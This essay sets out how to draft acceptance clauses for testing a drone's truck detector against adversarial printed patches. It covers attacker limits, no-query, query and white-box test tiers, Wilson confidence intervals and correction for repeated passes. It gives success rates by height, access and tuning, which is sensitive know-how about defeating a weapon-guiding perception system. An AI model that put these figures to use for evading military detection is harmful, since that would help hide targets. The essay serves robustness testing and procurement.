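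One tester downloads a published patch, prints it, lays it on a truck and flies the drone at 55 metres. The detector misses the truck on 4 of 100 passes, and the tester reports that it meets the requirement. Another tester gets the detector's weights from the supplier, designs a patch for this detector and flies at 25 metres. The detector misses the truck on 61 of 100 passes, and this tester reports that it fails. Both testers have followed the requirement as drafted. The draft also doesn't establish that a 4% miss rate is good enough, and a detector that guides a weapon might need to do better.

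Height alone could produce a gap of this size. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a two-metre printed decal on the roofs and cargo beds of vehicles seen from above. The target was a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle, and the attacker had its weights. With the camera almost directly overhead, the attack success rate fell steeply as the camera rose:

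| Height of camera | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 47 of 68 | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 10 of 55 | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 4 of 60 | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 2 of 55 | 4% |

Under a 10% ceiling, this model would fail below 40 metres and pass above that height. Pooling all four rows gives 26%, but that figure depends mostly on how many images came from each height.

### The clause

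A better version reads: "Against an attacker within the limits below, the system shall report the truck on at least 90% of scored passes." A pass is one flight over one truck. It is scored only if the system reported the same truck on a matching flight without the patch, so ordinary misses don't count as successful attacks.

| Parameter | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Keep the truck unreported for a whole pass |
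| What the attacker can alter | The truck's roof, but no image files or software |
| Patch | One flat printed sheet of up to 1 m², with the same design on every truck |
| Viewing distance | 30–40 m, camera within 20° of vertical, at most 3 cm of ground per pixel |
| Knowledge | Public information only |
| Query budget | 1,000 in total; the answers show reported trucks but no confidence scores |
| Tester's effort | 20 working days for two specialists, and 500 hours on a graphics processor |
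| Attempts | 300 scored passes over 30 trucks, ten for each truck |
| Success measure | Per pass, with the tracking software and reporting threshold used in service |
| Ceiling | 10%, which the upper end of a two-sided 95% Wilson interval must not reach |

The phrase "the same design on every truck" matters because attacks succeed more often when the design can change with each image. Shrestha and colleagues designed one printable decal to work on all vehicles, and it succeeded on 42% of 24 test images. When they designed a separate printable decal for each image, all 24 attacks succeeded. Nobody could carry out that second attack in practice, because an enemy cannot know the exact image in advance. But a tester who added patches to recorded video could still honestly report the higher success rate if the clause allowed a new design for each scene.

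The clause needs to set a minimum for the tester's effort because effective patches take tuning. In digital tests, Woo and Lee varied how smooth the pattern on the ground strips had to be. The strips cut the detector's confidence by 33% with no smoothing, 81% with moderate smoothing, and 47% with very heavy smoothing. The detector and the size of the strips stayed the same, so a tester who tried only one smoothness setting could have made the detector look much more robust than it was.

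Skill is harder to specify than time. In March 2025, DARPA told bidders that no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying or accrediting AI test teams. Unless such guidelines now exist, the clause has to describe the experience required, for example "has designed a printed patch that fooled a detector in an outdoor test". The testers should also be independent. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) proposes separating them from both the developers and the mission team, so that they can report bad news without fearing for their careers or working relationships.

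A 10% ceiling on misses per pass may be too generous for the mission. If ten patched trucks each pass under the drone once, and each independently has a 10% chance of going unreported, the chance that at least one goes unreported is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To keep that chance to 10%, the ceiling per pass would have to be about 1%. The clause suits a buyer who wants to find most of a convoy, but not a buyer looking for a single missile launcher among ten trucks.

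### Three tests of the same detector

The clause describes an enemy who can query the system briefly but has never seen the weights. Two further tests show what happens if the enemy has less or more access.

| | No-query test | Query test | White-box test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester receives | Brochures, 50 photographs from the air and any public model | The same, plus 1,000 answers from the detector with which to improve a surrogate | Weights, training data, a description of all defences and unlimited queries |
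| Enemy it represents | Has never handled the drone | Had a working drone for a short time | Has stolen or extracted the model |
| Scored passes | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Successful attacks | 2 (2%) | 20 (6.7%) | 42 (42%) |
| 95% Wilson interval | 0.6% to 7.0% | 4.4% to 10.1% | 32.8% to 51.8% |
| Use | Baseline | Decides acceptance | Stress test |

The no-query result suggests that an enemy who has never handled the drone will seldom hide a truck from it. If the detector had failed this test, the buyer could have rejected it at once, because keeping its details secret would not have protected it.

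The query test matches the enemy the buyer expects, so its result decides acceptance. The observed rate of 6.7% is below the ceiling, but the upper end of the interval is not, so the system has not yet met the clause. The supplier could limit what a captured drone reveals, or improve the detector and retest it.

The white-box result shows how much robustness the buyer would lose if the weights leaked, since an attacker who has them succeeds about six times as often as one with 1,000 queries. The buyer might pay for hardware that erases the model when a drone goes down, and prepare a replacement model. The National Academies suggest considering models held in reserve for battle, and a buyer who commissions one should test it under the same clause before it is needed.

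One team can run all three tests if it designs the patches in order of increasing access. It finishes the no-query patch and hands it to the buyer before sending its first query, and finishes the query patch before opening the weights. The flights can then happen in any order. By the white-box test, the team has worked on the detector for 60 days instead of 20, so some of the rise in success may come from experience rather than greater access. This doesn't affect the verdict, but the report should mention it.

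For the white-box test, the supplier must also hand over the right files. Smith and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories rate the trained model, the training data and the evaluation data as critical for adversarial testing, meaning testers cannot do it satisfactorily without them. They give the source code a lower priority. Testers can usually work around missing code, but at extra cost, so the contract should state who pays if the supplier withholds it.

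### Why 42% is not a forecast

The white-box test answers a conditional question: how often would the patch work if the enemy had everything? A forecast of battlefield losses also needs the chance that the enemy has everything and the share of trucks that carry a patch. Suppose the enemy has a 10% chance of getting the weights and puts patches on 5% of its trucks. If it otherwise does as well as the tester did with 1,000 queries, the patches would hide about one truck in 200:

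trucks hidden by patches = 0.05 × (0.10 × 42% + 0.90 × 6.7%) ≈ 0.5%

Both added figures are guesses and would probably remain guesses in a real programme. This is a good reason to keep them out of the acceptance test, which should measure only what a tester can observe.

The worst case could also be higher than 42%. Woo and Lee describe their white-box setting as giving an upper bound on vulnerability, and many researchers use similar language, but full knowledge helps only if the tester uses it well. Shrestha and colleagues attacked one model with full access to its weights and succeeded only 0.5% of the time, hardly better than the 0.3% for an ordinary decal of the same size. That result could have suggested that the model was nearly immune. But they noticed that the attack had been getting worse as the software refined it, so they changed the method and raised the success rate to 5.9%.

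A tester should therefore show that the attack was working before anyone relies on a good white-box result. The report can include a plot of the attack's progress and the result of running the same method on a model with known weaknesses. The tester should also try the patches from the two earlier tests and use whichever design does best in rehearsal. Otherwise a badly tuned white-box attack could make the detector look safer against an enemy with the weights than against one without them.

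### Twenty successes in 300 passes

The interval for the query test comes from a standard formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed result:

upper end = [p + z²/2n + z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. With p = 20/300 and n = 300, the upper end is about 10.1%. Changing the plus sign before the third term to a minus gives the lower end, about 4.4%. The true rate could plausibly be just above the 10% ceiling, so the test has not shown compliance at that level of confidence.

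Nor has it shown that the detector breaches the ceiling. With 300 independent passes, the possible results fall into three groups:

| Successful attacks in 300 | What the 95% interval shows |
|---|---|
| 0–19 | True rate below 10% |
| 20–40 | Neither |
| 41–300 | True rate above 10% |

The clause has to state whether results in the middle group pass. The illustrative version puts the burden of proof on the supplier, so a result of 20 successes does not pass. A clause that required the buyer to prove a breach would accept the same detector even with 40 successes, an observed rate of 13.3%.

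"95% confidence" is also incomplete, because the limit could be one-sided or two-sided. If the parties care only about the upper end, they may prefer a one-sided limit, for which z is 1.645. The upper limit for 20 successes is then 9.4%, and the detector passes. Either convention is acceptable, but the contract should name one or state the largest permitted number of successes (19 for two-sided, 21 for one-sided), which is much harder to dispute than a formula.

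A supplier needs some margin, because a detector whose true rate is exactly 6.7% will fail the two-sided test slightly more often than not. At a true rate of 5%, it will fail about 12% of the time. More passes also help, since 40 successes in 600 is still 6.7% but lowers the upper end of the interval to about 9.0%. The parties have to agree on the number of passes in advance, however, because a supplier who can ask for another 100 after every disappointing result will eventually meet the requirement by chance.

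All these figures assume that the passes are independent, but ten flights over the same truck are not. If one truck has an unusual roof, the patch may work on it every time. A common correction divides the number of passes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of passes per truck and ρ, from 0 to 1, measures how alike the results for one truck are. If ρ is 0.1, 300 passes over 30 trucks count as about 158 independent passes, and the upper end for a rate of 6.7% rises to about 11.7%. If the 300 passes cover only ten trucks, they count as about 77, and the upper end is about 14.5%. The clause should therefore fix the number of trucks as well as the number of passes, and specify how the tester will correct for repeated flights.

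Shrestha and colleagues handle this problem more carefully than most. They calculate their simulated intervals by vehicle instead of by image, and warn that the three vehicles they set aside for testing are too few to show much. Their physical test illustrates how little a clean result may prove. They put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that imitated a drone's view. None of the 21 attacks in the intended range succeeded. For a test with no successes, the exact one-sided 95% limit is:

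upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 21, this limit is 13.3%, so even 21 trials without a success would not satisfy a 10% ceiling, which would take 29. The 21 pairs of photographs also came from only seven camera positions. If the results from each position were so alike that they amounted to one trial, the limit would be about 35%.

### What to fix and what to report

A parameter has to be fixed before the test if changing it afterwards could turn a pass into a failure. Everything else can wait for the report, where it helps the buyer use the system and write the next contract.

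| Matter | Fixed before the test (illustrative) | Reported with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 1,000 queries, no scores | How success grew with the number of queries |
| Patch | 1 m² on the roof | Results for a plain sheet of the same size and for a 1.5 m² patch |
| Distance | 30–40 m | Results at 40–60 m |
| Effort | 20 days for two specialists | The day on which the first patch worked, and what it cost |
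| Success | Truck unreported for a whole pass | Share of frames missed, and longest gap between detections |
| Verdict | At most 19 successes in 300 | White-box and no-query results |

The plain sheet is a control, and its result should not change the verdict, because a commander who loses sight of a truck is no better off if blank paper would have hidden it too. The result is more useful to the supplier, who can use it to judge how much of the failure the adversarial pattern caused. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, one detector lost 5.3% of vehicles under an optimised decal and 4.9% under an ordinary decal of the same size, so training it to resist adversarial patterns would have solved very little of the problem.

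The report should also list what the testers could not examine and the risks that each omission creates, as Smith and colleagues ask. If bad weather prevented flights in low sun, for example, "not tested in low sun" should appear next to the success rate, so that the buyer knows before the system is in service.

The clause can cite an adversary tier to justify its values, for example: "Analysts expect a tier 3 enemy on the Joint Staff's 2022 scale. They judge that it could keep a working drone for about a day and assign two specialists for a month." The contract should add that the values prevail if they conflict with the tier. Otherwise a supplier who fails could argue that no tier 3 enemy would have found that patch, and the parties would again be arguing over what the tier means.

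### Objections to precise clauses

The most serious objection is that suppliers will design for the test. A supplier who knows that the patch will be one square metre on a roof can train the detector on thousands of such patches and ignore other attacks. The National Academies found that defences built against known attacks are not effective against novel ones, so such a detector might do well in the test but badly in the field.

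The buyer can reduce this problem by publishing the limits to bidders but withholding the patch designs, truck models and test sites. Suppliers then know how strong the attacker is but not what the attack will look like. They can still design to the limits, but if one square metre is the largest sheet the enemy can use, the buyer wants a detector that resists every sheet up to that size. The unscored flights with a 1.5 m² patch would reveal a detector whose performance collapses just beyond the limit. A vague clause doesn't avoid the problem, because it lets a supplier choose the test as well as design for it.

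Another objection is that a precise clause reveals the buyer's assumptions. An enemy who reads that the detector has to withstand 1,000 queries will try to make 10,000, and one who reads "30–40 m" learns how low the drone is likely to fly. Test materials are sensitive too. The National Academies warn that an enemy who merely sees the training and test data can use them to find ways to make the system fail, and they advise classifying work on attacking and defending military AI at an appropriate level.

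The usual remedy is a public clause that names the parameters and a classified annex that contains their values. But then companies without security clearances cannot bid, and outside researchers cannot point out a foolish assumption. It would therefore be better to classify selectively. Hiding the patch area protects very little, because an enemy can measure the roof of its own truck. Disclosing the expected number of queries would reveal more, and disclosing the test results would reveal the most, because an enemy who read "42% with the weights" would learn exactly what the weights are worth.

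Precision also costs money. The three tests need 500 scored passes and at least as many matching flights without a patch. At six minutes each, 1,000 flights take 100 hours. The trucks, the sites and the testers' 60 days cost extra. A small programme may not be able to afford this.

The buyer can save some money by flying the query test first. If the detector passes, the no-query flights add little, because an enemy with less access should normally do no better. Kapusta and colleagues also want programmes to reuse evidence from existing safety and cybersecurity reviews, so that developers don't repeat similar tests for different offices. If the buyer still can't afford 300 passes, it can raise the ceiling or accept a lower level of confidence, and record that it did so. With 100 passes and the same two-sided rule, the detector would meet the requirement only if the attack succeeded at most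 four times, so a good detector would be more likely to fail by chance.

Exact values also go out of date, and a supplier may insist on them long after the enemy's methods have changed, so the contract needs review dates. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes to the system, and when someone identifies an unforeseen risk. For the truck detector, the buyer might review the limits every 12 months, and within 30 days if the enemy captures a drone intact (both figures are illustrative). After such a loss, the white-box test would decide acceptance, and the detector that narrowly missed the ceiling at 6.7% would exceed it at 42%. The contract should state whether the supplier or the buyer pays to fix that.
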